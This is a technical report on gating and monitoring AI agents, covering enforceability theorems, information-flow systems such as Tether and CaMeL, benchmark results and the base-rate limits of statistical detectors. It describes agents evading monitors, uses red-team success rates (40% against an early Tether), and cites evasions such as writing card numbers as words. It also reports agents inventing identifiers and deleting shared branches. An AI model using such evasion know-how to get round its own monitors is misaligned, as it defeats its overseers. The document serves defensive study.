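The theorem applies to gates that decide on each proposed action before it takes effect, based on that action and the effects so far. Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent, two conditions taken from earlier work on monitors. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals can make it allow a bad prefix. It is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything in a run that complies with the policy. In Ray's terms, a gate that meets both conditions enforces the policy "effectively". Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound.

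The gates in the theorem are register automata, simple machines with a finite set of states, a fixed number of slots for storing data such as a name, and counters like those for P2. T is the set of tests the machine may apply to its data and counters, such as "is this sum at most 1,000?". Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no answers that come from outside the machine and are assumed to be correct. Good(P) is the set of all finite sequences of actions that contain no bad prefix of P. RA[T; Π] is the class of policies P for which such a machine can recognise Good(P), and Ray writes membership in terms of Good(P).

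Theorem 1 then says that, for any policy P that allows at least one run:

a deterministic (T; Π)-gate can effectively enforce P ⇔ P is a safety policy and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

A gate can enforce a policy without blocking anything harmless if and only if every violation becomes evident at a definite point that the gate can recognise.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. A machine that recognises good prefixes runs alongside the agent, and the gate refuses any action that would take the machine into a bad state. The gate is sound because the machine never enters a bad state, and transparent because a compliant run would never lead it into one.

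For the other direction, suppose a gate effectively enforces a policy that is not a safety policy. Then some forbidden run x has no bad prefix, so after each of its steps there is still a compliant way to finish. Let the agent propose the steps of x one by one. At every step, the history could be the start of a compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the step. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that this limit still applies if the gate makes random decisions or replaces an action with a safer one. The gate must also tell good prefixes from bad ones, so it provides the required recogniser.

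Like Rhodes and Kang's lemma about complete records, the theorem assumes nothing about the language model, so for a rule like P2 it makes no difference how intelligent or compromised the agent is. The theorem does assume that the gate sees every effect and that nobody can tamper with the gate, both of which Anderson required. Ray acknowledges that much of the mathematics is older than AI agents. The theorem establishes how far that mathematics applies when actions contain data and cannot be undone.

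### "Every payment is eventually confirmed"

A sensible rule can fall outside the theorem. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A run with an unconfirmed payment can still comply later, so there is no bad prefix. The gate has to decide whether to allow a payment when the assistant proposes it. Blocking the payment interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come, but allowing it lets the money go when the confirmation may never arrive.

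A more powerful kind of monitor can enforce this rule. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back the payment while the program continues as if it had been made, then release it once the confirmation arrives. Edit automata can therefore enforce renewal properties, the paper's term for policies under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through acceptable points infinitely often. Every safety policy is a renewal property, and so are rules such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

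This depends on whether the monitor can simulate an action's result before allowing the action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email. The recipient must actually receive the email before replying. Bank transfers pose the same problem whenever the confirmation depends on the money arriving. File changes are easier because a coding agent can work on a copy of the company's code, and the gate can release the whole set of changes after they pass their tests, much as a database holds back a transaction until it is complete.

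For actions that cannot wait, a company can change the rule to a safety policy such as "After a payment, the assistant may do at most ten other things before the confirmation." A gate enforces this policy by refusing the eleventh action. The confirmation may still never come, in which case the assistant is stuck. Schneider describes the same limit in online shopping, where a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking a payment but cannot make the seller deliver.

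### Rules that nobody can check in advance

A gate may enforce every rule correctly and still contain a rule that never blocks anything. For example, a mistyped condition can make a rule impossible to trigger, and the team may then take the lack of blocked actions as a sign that all is well. One precaution is a tool that checks whether any sequence of actions could break a given set of rules.

Ray proves that whether such a tool can exist depends on the rule language. It cannot exist for a language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, because a machine with two such counters, called a Minsky machine, can simulate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule set that carries out one instruction of a Minsky machine at each action and reaches its forbidden state exactly when the machine halts. A tool that could determine whether the forbidden state is reachable would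 therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve.

A gate can easily enforce even this rule set, because it only has to carry out one instruction per action. But the people who set the rules cannot work out the rules' overall effect beforehand.

They can know if they accept a less expressive language. In the one Ray proposes, counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a rule about one recipient cannot use another recipient's counter. The question is then decidable and in PSPACE, meaning that the memory needed to answer it grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, though the time may grow much faster.

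Two simplifications make this possible. First, the tool treats all totals above the cap as one value, because all of them are forbidden. With a cap of $1,000 and whole-dollar amounts, this leaves 1,002 cases instead of infinitely many. Second, the tool examines one recipient instead of an unlimited number. Recipients do not affect each other, so if any sequence of transfers can break the cap, a sequence involving only one recipient can. Ray supports the proof with a program that exhaustively compares the simplified and full versions, but only for short sequences and caps up to three.

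The modest language covers P2 and P3, as well as rate limits and rules that require a login before access, but ordinary business rules can fall outside it. For example, "Refunds to a customer must never exceed that customer's purchases" compares one counter with another, and Ray warns that such comparisons can make the language as powerful as one whose counters can go down. A person may easily understand a single such rule, but a team that allows them freely can no longer be sure that a tool will always be able to check its rules.

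Whether an algorithm can decide if a policy is enforceable similarly depends on the class of policy. Basin found that the problem is PSPACE-complete for policies that a finite-state machine can describe, and undecidable for the larger class of context-free policies, which can require arbitrarily deep nesting, such as matching every opening action with a closing one.

### Where the certainty ends

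Only half of P1, the rule about personal data, is as simple as the other two rules. The gate can look up the recipient in the approved list, but "this text contains personal data" is a semantic predicate, a condition that depends on meaning.

Theorem 1 handles this through Π, the answers that the gate takes as true. If Π includes a correct answer to "does this text contain personal data?" for every email, the gate enforces P1 perfectly. No known program can supply such answers. For example, a sentence about "the woman in flat 12 who had the operation" doesn't name her, but her neighbours would know who she is. In practice, a classifier or a language model makes the judgement, and both make mistakes. When it misses personal data, the gate applies its rule correctly but still sends the email. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the answers in Π are correct. Ray, like Solko-Breslin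 and colleagues, uses probability for rules of this kind.

A gate can guarantee an exact rule, such as blocking any text that contains a 16-digit card number. Replacing the predicate with that rule changes the policy, however, and an agent under an attacker's influence can evade the new rule by writing the digits out as words.

A safer replacement, based on Schneider's observation about stricter policies, is "Never email anyone who is not on the approved list." This policy contains no semantic predicate, and any run that obeys it also obeys P1. However, it blocks even harmless emails to anyone not on the list, which may be acceptable for an assistant that writes internal summaries but unworkable for one that answers the public.

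P2 and P3 also depend on facts from outside the gate, though these are usually easier to get right. P2 counts recipients by whatever identifies them in the transfer, so one person with three accounts has three caps. P3 applies only once the revocation reaches the gate. If the user clicks "revoke" in one application and the update takes five minutes to arrive, the assistant can keep sending for those five minutes.

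### Secrets and sets of runs

Companies often want a policy broader than P1, namely that secrets should not influence what outsiders see. A perfect judge of individual emails would not be enough to enforce this.

Suppose an assistant has access to a confidential list of planned redundancies. An employee asks whether to book a training course for the spring, and it answers, "I'd wait a little." The reply contains no personal data, but it is a leak if the assistant would have answered differently had the employee not been on the list. If the assistant gives everyone the same advice, the reply is harmless. The two cases can't be distinguished from this run alone, because the difference lies in how the assistant would have replied in a run that did not happen.

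Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. An ordinary policy is a set of permitted runs, and it judges each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it judges the system as a whole. The standard example is noninterference. Let T be the set of all runs that a system can produce. In its original form, for deterministic systems, the condition is:

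for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

An outsider who sees only the public events can then never tell whether any secret inputs existed. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for handling such conditions, including monitoring methods, all of which have to relate several runs to one another. This is awkward with an agent because a hosted model may word its answer differently on identical prompts. If an investigator reran the request with the employee's name removed from the list, one changed reply would prove little.

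Gates have a further problem with hyperproperties because they work by removing runs, which can never break a safety policy but can break noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a gate removes every run in which the output differs from the secret, all the remaining runs were permitted before, but the system now reveals the secret every time. Similarly, if a gate blocked replies only to employees on the redundancy list, those employees could learn from the block that they were on it.

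Practical systems therefore enforce a stricter safety policy in place of noninterference, such as Schneider's rule against sending after a file read. If the sales assistant can send nothing after it opens the customer list, its contents cannot influence any message. The rule also forbids the assistant's ordinary task of emailing a summary of customer records.

A gate can enforce a finer rule if data is labeled. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe some recent agent systems that label data as confidential and keep the label attached as the agent uses the data, so that a gate can stop it from going to the wrong recipient. The gate's check is exact once the labels are in place. But nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so a guarantee requires labeling everything the model writes after it reads confidential data. Even a message that says only "Thursday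 works for me" then gets the label, and the gate will block it from going to an outsider.

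## How gates perform on real agent tasks

Coding agents are hard to gate because they work mainly through shell commands, and a gate cannot reliably determine from a script's text what the script will do. If the gate lets the command run to observe its effects, data may leave before the gate can act.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The system, also called Tether, runs each command in an isolated environment, works out what the command did, and then decides whether to allow its effects outside that environment. The team, from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, tested it on recorded runs of coding agents. The results are impressive, but they cover fewer situations than the headline figure suggests.

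### How Tether checks a command

Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It starts the command on top of a disposable file layer. The command can read the machine's real files, but everything it writes goes into temporary storage. A local proxy holds every outgoing network request.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program.
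3. Tether translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including read, copy, delete and upload.
4. A monitor checks each abstract action against the policy and updates a set of sensitivity labels.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether can't hold network requests until the last step, because a command may need the reply before it can continue. So it checks each held request against the actions so far and immediately forwards or drops it.

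The translation in step 3 is the difficult part. Tether keeps a list of the files that each program has read. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy. If the program prints to the terminal, where the agent will read the output, Tether records a read. If it sends data to a website, Tether records an upload of every file on the list. These are cautious guesses, because system calls don't generally show which data went where. A script that reads one file and then writes something unrelated to another still counts as copying.

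The labels work as follows. Let σ(f) be the label on the contents of file f, and let T be the label on the agent's context, meaning the text the model has received so far. The policy in the tests has four levels of confidentiality, Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and a ⊔ b means the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside some details about folders, the main updates are:

- When the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
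- When the agent writes to f, σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
- When a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f).

The third update makes Tether less restrictive than a gate that labels everything the model writes as confidential once it has handled a confidential file. Copying a file does not put its contents into the model's prompt, so it does not change the label on the agent's later messages.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

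Suppose an agent may read a company's server inventory, servers.csv, for local checks but must not send it to an outside site. It may upload a status report, report.txt, to that site. The inventory is initially labeled Sensitive, and every other file is initially labeled Public. The policy has one rule, which allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
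|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Upload report.txt | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Copy servers.csv to report.txt | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

Commands 1 and 3 are identical, so a gate that checks each command on its own must allow both or refuse both. Tether allows the copy because it is harmless by itself, and the new label then stops the upload.

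The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate files. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon that checks a log of past events. Dogwood can block command 3, but it needs another rule if the data passes through one intermediate file and yet another if it passes through two. A single rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would cover every case, but it would also block a harmless report made from a public template.

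Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The policy used in the tests has 24 rules, and the team proved that it satisfies seven broader requirements. One of these is that if a run starts without Secret data in the agent's context, no permitted sequence of actions, however long, can bring any in.

But the proofs concern abstract actions, so if step 3 misses a way of moving data, the data can still leak even though the proof is valid. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by generating random file operations with known correct answers, and by telling another agent to get past the monitor. That agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third version, after the team fixed the gaps it found. This is useful evidence, but Anderson's warning about break-in exercises applies too. The code that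 everyone has to trust includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the proxy and the translation itself, which is a lot to verify.

### What the 100% covers

The tests replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest consists of system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in ten simulated production environments. In the benign runs the agent did only its assigned task, while in the adversarial runs it also pursued a harmful one. For comparison, the tests included Auto Mode, the language-model reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, both with its default instructions and with Tether's policy added.

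| Benchmark | Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
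| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether was clearly better on the first benchmark. On the second, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many benign runs as Tether, and some companies might prefer that trade-off.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected system files the task had not called for, and seven were connections to websites the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct, and a company might agree. The other 17 are harder to justify. A search through a whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether must treat the agent as having read them all.

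The perfect score depends on which runs the team counted. It left out runs that relied on outside services it could not imitate, and runs it could not replay to the end. From the rest, it kept only those in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The excluded runs were of two main kinds:

- In 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, someone would have to judge the content of the agent's work. If an agent may edit a program, for example, the harm may lie in what the new code does, and no rule about the flow of data will reveal it.
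- A further 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases, which Tether does not yet trace in detail. It can still stop these runs or refer them to a person, by forbidding such processes and connections altogether.

The paper gives no counts for these groups and does not make clear whether the percentages refer to all replayable runs or only to the excluded ones. Either way, the exclusions are large. The 100% means that Tether blocked every attack that worked through channels it could trace, but a company cannot assume that attackers will keep to those channels. Forbidding the other channels guarantees that attacks cannot use them, but it would seriously limit an agent whose job is to maintain a database.

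The false-positive rates also warrant some caution. The team refined its policy by trying successive versions on benchmark runs, so a test on runs not used for tuning would be more convincing. The replays do not show how many tasks an agent would finish with Tether switched on, because a recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal.

### CaMeL, FIDES and AgentSpec

Several influential designs came out in 2025, and each offers a different guarantee.

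CaMeL separates the user's instructions from the data the agent reads. One model writes a program from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text such as web pages. A sentence hidden in a web page therefore cannot add a step to the program. It could still change a value the program uses, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and where it may go. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL stopped every attack for some models and lowered task success by 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

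FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, attaches confidentiality and trust labels to data and checks them at each tool call. It guarantees that labelled data cannot reach a tool the policy bars it from. Sistla and colleagues point out that both designs need to know in advance what each tool does. That works for "send email" but not for an arbitrary shell command.

AgentSpec is simpler. Each of its rules triggers a response, such as blocking the action, when a specified event occurs and a condition holds. The guarantee covers only situations that somebody wrote a rule for, and the rules don't track data from one step to the next. AgentSpec can still be effective in a narrow setting. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reports that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code agents and all hazardous actions by embodied ones.

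Later systems try to cover more situations or reduce the work of writing rules. FORGE, first released as PCAS, records which events led to which others and applies rules to that history. On six selected customer-service tasks, it raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90. Dogwood and Tether also take past actions into account. In Progent, a language model writes new rules for each user request, and fixed code enforces them.

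Yu and colleagues tested Progent against their own system, NOMOS, which derives one fixed set of rules from a company's written policy. On simulated banking tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, and NOMOS cut it to zero. Most of Progent's failures involved requests like "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name the recipient, so rules based only on the request cannot specify the right account. NOMOS had a rule that the agent may pay only recipients whom the user named or had paid before. That rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

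### The verifier tax

A gate can block most forbidden actions and the agent may still rarely complete its work properly. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) presents the best-known evidence for this objection. The study used τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks with written rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. A verifier examined each proposed action and could send it back for revision.

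In one setting, the verifier intercepted 94% of the actions that broke a rule. But the rate of safe success, the paper's term for completing a task correctly without breaking any rules, was below 5% in most settings. Agents with the verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without it.

The full results make the objection weaker than it sounds:

| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, with verifier | Safe successes, with verifier |
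|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier here is the version that knew the policy rules. The small models failed most tasks with or without supervision, so there were almost no safe successes for the verifier to turn into failures. Agents with the verifier used more tokens, but part of the increase came from a separate planning step that the other agents did not have.

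The verifier was also not a gate in this report's sense, because it was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, and it let the last proposal through after three refusals in a row. This override occurred in only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result. The larger problem was that agents made up customer and order numbers instead of looking them up, which accounted for more than 93% of the rule violations by GPT-OSS-20B in retail. A language model reading a tool call may be unable to tell a real customer number from an invented one. Sah and colleagues recommend a deterministic check that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result.

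The 94% figure is also ambiguous, because the paper describes it in one place as a share of forbidden proposals and in another as a share of episodes. Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their survey, but note that it rests on this single study and needs replication.

The study does show that agents of this kind often fail to recover from a refusal. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent did not find an acceptable alternative. A company that adds a gate therefore needs to test what its agent does after a refusal.

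### Simple gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that gates can help an agent do its job. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. An agent can cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and tell the customer that nothing went wrong. In their baseline runs, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

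The gates are four short programs that check the relevant records before a change goes through. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. With these gates, an agent running on gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 42.0% of runs, up from 29.6%. A second experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

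Blocking an action can raise the success rate because an error such as wrongly cancelling a booking makes the task fail permanently. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the booking stays unchanged, and the agent learns why and can try something else. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that giving the agent this reason may account for some of the improvement.

The two studies differ in several ways:

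| | *The Verifier Tax* | *Reason Less, Verify More* |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the action | A language model | Short programs that read the database |
| Model calls added by each check | At least one | None |
| Agent's model | GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B | gpt-4o-mini, with a smaller test of gpt-5.2 |
| After repeated refusals | Accepts the third proposal | Keeps refusing |
| Main measure | Correct final data with no rule broken on the way | Correct final data |

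The last row shows why the second study does not fully answer the first. An agent might break a rule that none of the four gates covers and still end with the correct data. In testing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues measured violations as well as task success. The share of data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the τ²-bench airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Success on the airline tasks rose on most of their measures. Deterministic gates can therefore improve compliance without reducing success, at least on tasks with clear rules and good records.

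Reddy and colleagues' gates brought no benefit in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already check many of the rules. Successes went from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. In the airline tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which fired 161 times and was right every time. The baggage gate fired 42 times and was wrong 40 times. The improvement with gpt-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, suggests that stronger models benefit too, though the team did not replicate that test.

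Fixed rules can also make agent runs more expensive. A check may take microseconds, but the agent can spend much longer responding to a refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) studied coding agents under a strict policy derived from NIST's security guidance. On the two tasks it examined most closely, the median cost of a run roughly tripled, even where the agent succeeded. Nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code after the policy blocked the usual route.

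A more closely fitted policy can reduce this interference. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a gate that tracks earlier actions, reports 43 successes in 80 runs with its policies and 45 without them. A language model generated the policies without access to the agent's environment. They often blocked legitimate work when they relied on wrong assumptions about the data or left out a tool the agent needed.

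### Turning a written policy into rules

Company policies are written for people, so somebody has to translate them into rules that a gate can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that recent systems give strong guarantees only if the policy they receive is correct, and that many use a language model for the translation without anyone validating its output. It proposes a demanding test of correctness, which requires the written policy and its formal version to lead to the same decision in every situation the system can get into.

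Research on planning shows how a translation can look right and still be wrong. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, asked language models to translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into a formal language called PDDL. They then compared each translation with a correct one, using an algorithm that recognises when two differently written problems mean the same thing. For GPT-4o:

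- 96.1% of the translations were valid PDDL.
- 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve.
- 24.8% described the problem in the original text.

The best model with additional training reached 34.2%. These are 2024 models working on toy problems, and many of their errors came from confusing two versions of the same standard problem, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a current model would translate a security policy. The gap between the second and third figures matters more. A program can easily check that a translation is valid and usable, but Zuo and colleagues could check its meaning only because they already had the right answer, which a company translating its own policy does not have.

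Recent work on agent policies has found similar errors. Yu and colleagues had a language model propose rules based on the τ²-bench policies and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for airlines and 13% of those for retail. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until then, including the authentication tools, so no conversation could start. Another candidate rule required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. A much larger model made fewer of these mistakes but still made some.

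NOMOS catches these defects without another language model by comparing each proposed rule with the list of available tools, the inputs they accept and the conditions they can satisfy. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it cannot establish that a rule has the same meaning as the policy. It also examines rules one at a time, so it can miss cases where two individually acceptable rules block each other.

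Yu and colleagues look for errors of meaning by replaying the rules on old runs by an agent without a gate and checking whether any rule would have blocked a suspicious amount of successful work. In a telecoms example, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This test would not detect rules that permit too much.

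Formal proofs can help with that kind of error. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write their policy and to look for proofs that the policy met the seven requirements. The model doesn't have to be reliable at finding proofs, because Lean rejects invalid ones. Someone still has to state the requirements correctly, but seven requirements are easier to review than 24 rules with their lists of exceptions.

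*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) limits the model to reading each sentence of the policy and filling in a fixed form. Ordinary code builds the rules from the forms. Another step translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. A person reviews any flagged rules before the policy takes effect, but a mistranslation that no check flags may still get through.

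## Statistical detection and the problem of rare events

A gate can enforce only written rules, and some violations are hard to write rules for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their laptop. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also block users who do want to delete them.

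A statistical detector scores recorded behaviour and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. It can detect behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. It also makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, most alerts are false, even from a good detector.

### Baselines, sequence models and language-model judges

A behavioural baseline describes normal activity in numbers. Suppose the sales assistant reads 40 customer records in an average session, with a standard deviation of 10. A session that reads 400 records is 36 standard deviations above the average and raises an alert, although nobody wrote a rule about 400 records. Baselines can also flag new combinations, such as a service reading a table it has never read before. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) gives an example well suited to baselines, in which an agent stuck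 in a loop calls an internal service thousands of times a minute.

Statistical detection is appealing because it may catch people who abuse legitimate privileges in ways that are hard to write into a policy, as Axelsson (2000) described in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Its weakness is that an attacker can gradually train the system to treat the abuse as normal.

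A sequence model analyzes the order of events. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes the usual steps: split the log into sessions or time windows, convert each one into a form the model can process, and compute a score. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes one of the simplest versions, which flags an event if it rarely follows the two events before it. If the sales assistant normally reads records, writes a file and sends an email, this model could flag "read, compress, upload" even if the assistant is allowed to do each of those things separately.

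More elaborate statistical detectors need more preparation. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis compares each new trace with templates learned from earlier ones and scores above 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But it needs someone to supply labelled templates for every scenario. MindGuard uses numbers from inside the agent's model, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot see.

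A language-model judge reads the trace as text, often together with the user's request, so it can detect a mismatch between the two, such as a deletion that goes further than a request to "clean up" implied. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has built such a detector for whole sessions. The detector splits long traces into overlapping pieces, passes suspicious ones to a second stage for judgement, and combines the results into one finding per session.

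A language model used as a judge can sound convincing when it is wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to look for misbehaviour in 20,574 real coding sessions, then used a second pass to check whether the evidence supported each finding. Only 16,118 of the 29,896 findings (53.9%) survived. The first pass had sometimes flagged behaviour as improper when it hadn't bothered the developer. At other times it had attributed a failure to the agent when the real explanation was in a file or tool call missing from the log. A better judge might avoid the first kind of error, but avoiding the second also requires logs that include those files and tool calls.

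### Why baselines fit agents badly

Baselines work best when future behaviour resembles past behaviour. Most employees keep similar hours and do similar work from week to week, and a payroll program runs the same code every month. But an agent's behaviour can change overnight because somebody edited its prompt, upgraded its model or gave it a new tool. A detector using the old baseline then flags ordinary work. The team can let the detector learn a new baseline, but anything bad that happens during the learning period becomes part of that baseline.

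An agent's normal behaviour may vary widely even when the agent itself has not changed. Splunk's Kamal Hathi told Asharq Al-Awsat that an agent may need only a few calls for one task and a much longer chain for another that looks similar. If the standard deviation in the sales example were 200 records instead of 10, the session with 400 records would be only 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and many detectors would not flag it. Separate baselines for each task and agent version would be narrower, but each would be based on less historical data.

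Unusual behaviour is also a poor sign of wrongdoing when an agent acts for a user. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company machines, notes that an agent does what its user asked, with the user's own rights. Whether the company has authorised the agent depends on identity and policy, so it may not show in the agent's behaviour. The study includes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script, use the same shell and make the same pattern of connections, but connect to different remote services. A detector that ignores the service's identity must flag both or neither, as it must for any two runs that leave identical logs.

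These arguments are based on how the method works, and the size of the problem surely varies. A baseline might work quite well for an agent that performs one narrow task with a fixed model, but almost certainly would not for a general coding assistant.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, and one in 10,000 contains a violation. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 violations. It will also flag about 1,000 of the other 99,990 sessions, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real.

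In general, let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A proportion br of all sessions are violations that the detector flags, and a proportion (1 − b)f are harmless sessions that it flags. Precision is the first divided by the total:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' theorem. Half the alerts are real when the two parts are equal, so

f = br / (1 − b)

In the example, this gives a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, or one false alert in about 10,500 harmless sessions. The detector's rate would have to fall by a factor of 105 to reach this.

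| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 48.7% |
| 0.0095% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 1 | 90.5% |

Better recall would barely improve precision. If the detector found all 10 violations but kept its 1% false-positive rate, precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate for half the alerts to be real.

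Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, using the example of a small installation that produced a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day and ten records for each, 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at the same false-positive rate would reduce that share only to 58%. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more harmless records without a matching increase in attacks. Agents seem likely to have the same effect because they make hundreds of tool calls per request.

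Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a common measure of performance, but it is nearly useless for rare events. In the example, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate. Splunk's *Agent and model evaluation* advertises evaluators that reach about 95% accuracy after roughly five corrections. That may be good enough for grading answers, but it is weak evidence that the evaluators can find rare violations.

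Balanced test sets can also overstate a detector's precision when real cases are rare. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested monitors on sets of 50 cases that warranted disclosure to the user and 50 that did not. The detector in the example would have 99% precision on such a set. The study reports recall and false-positive rates instead, so readers can apply their own base rate. But with only 50 harmless cases, a single false alarm adds two percentage points to the false-positive rate, so the test cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

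It also matters whether a false-positive rate is measured per tool call or per session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect when an agent is about to leak information. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless tool calls, the probe raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes. If the flags had been independent, the figure would have been about 69%. A security team that read "5% false-positive rate" as 5% of sessions would expect far too few flagged sessions. Of the calls the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks, but that figure also depends on how common leaks were in the test.

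An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert in the original example would need about 168 hours to find nine or ten violations, but would probably stop looking carefully. Axelsson relied on studies of power station and paper mill operators because he had no experiments on security staff to cite. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

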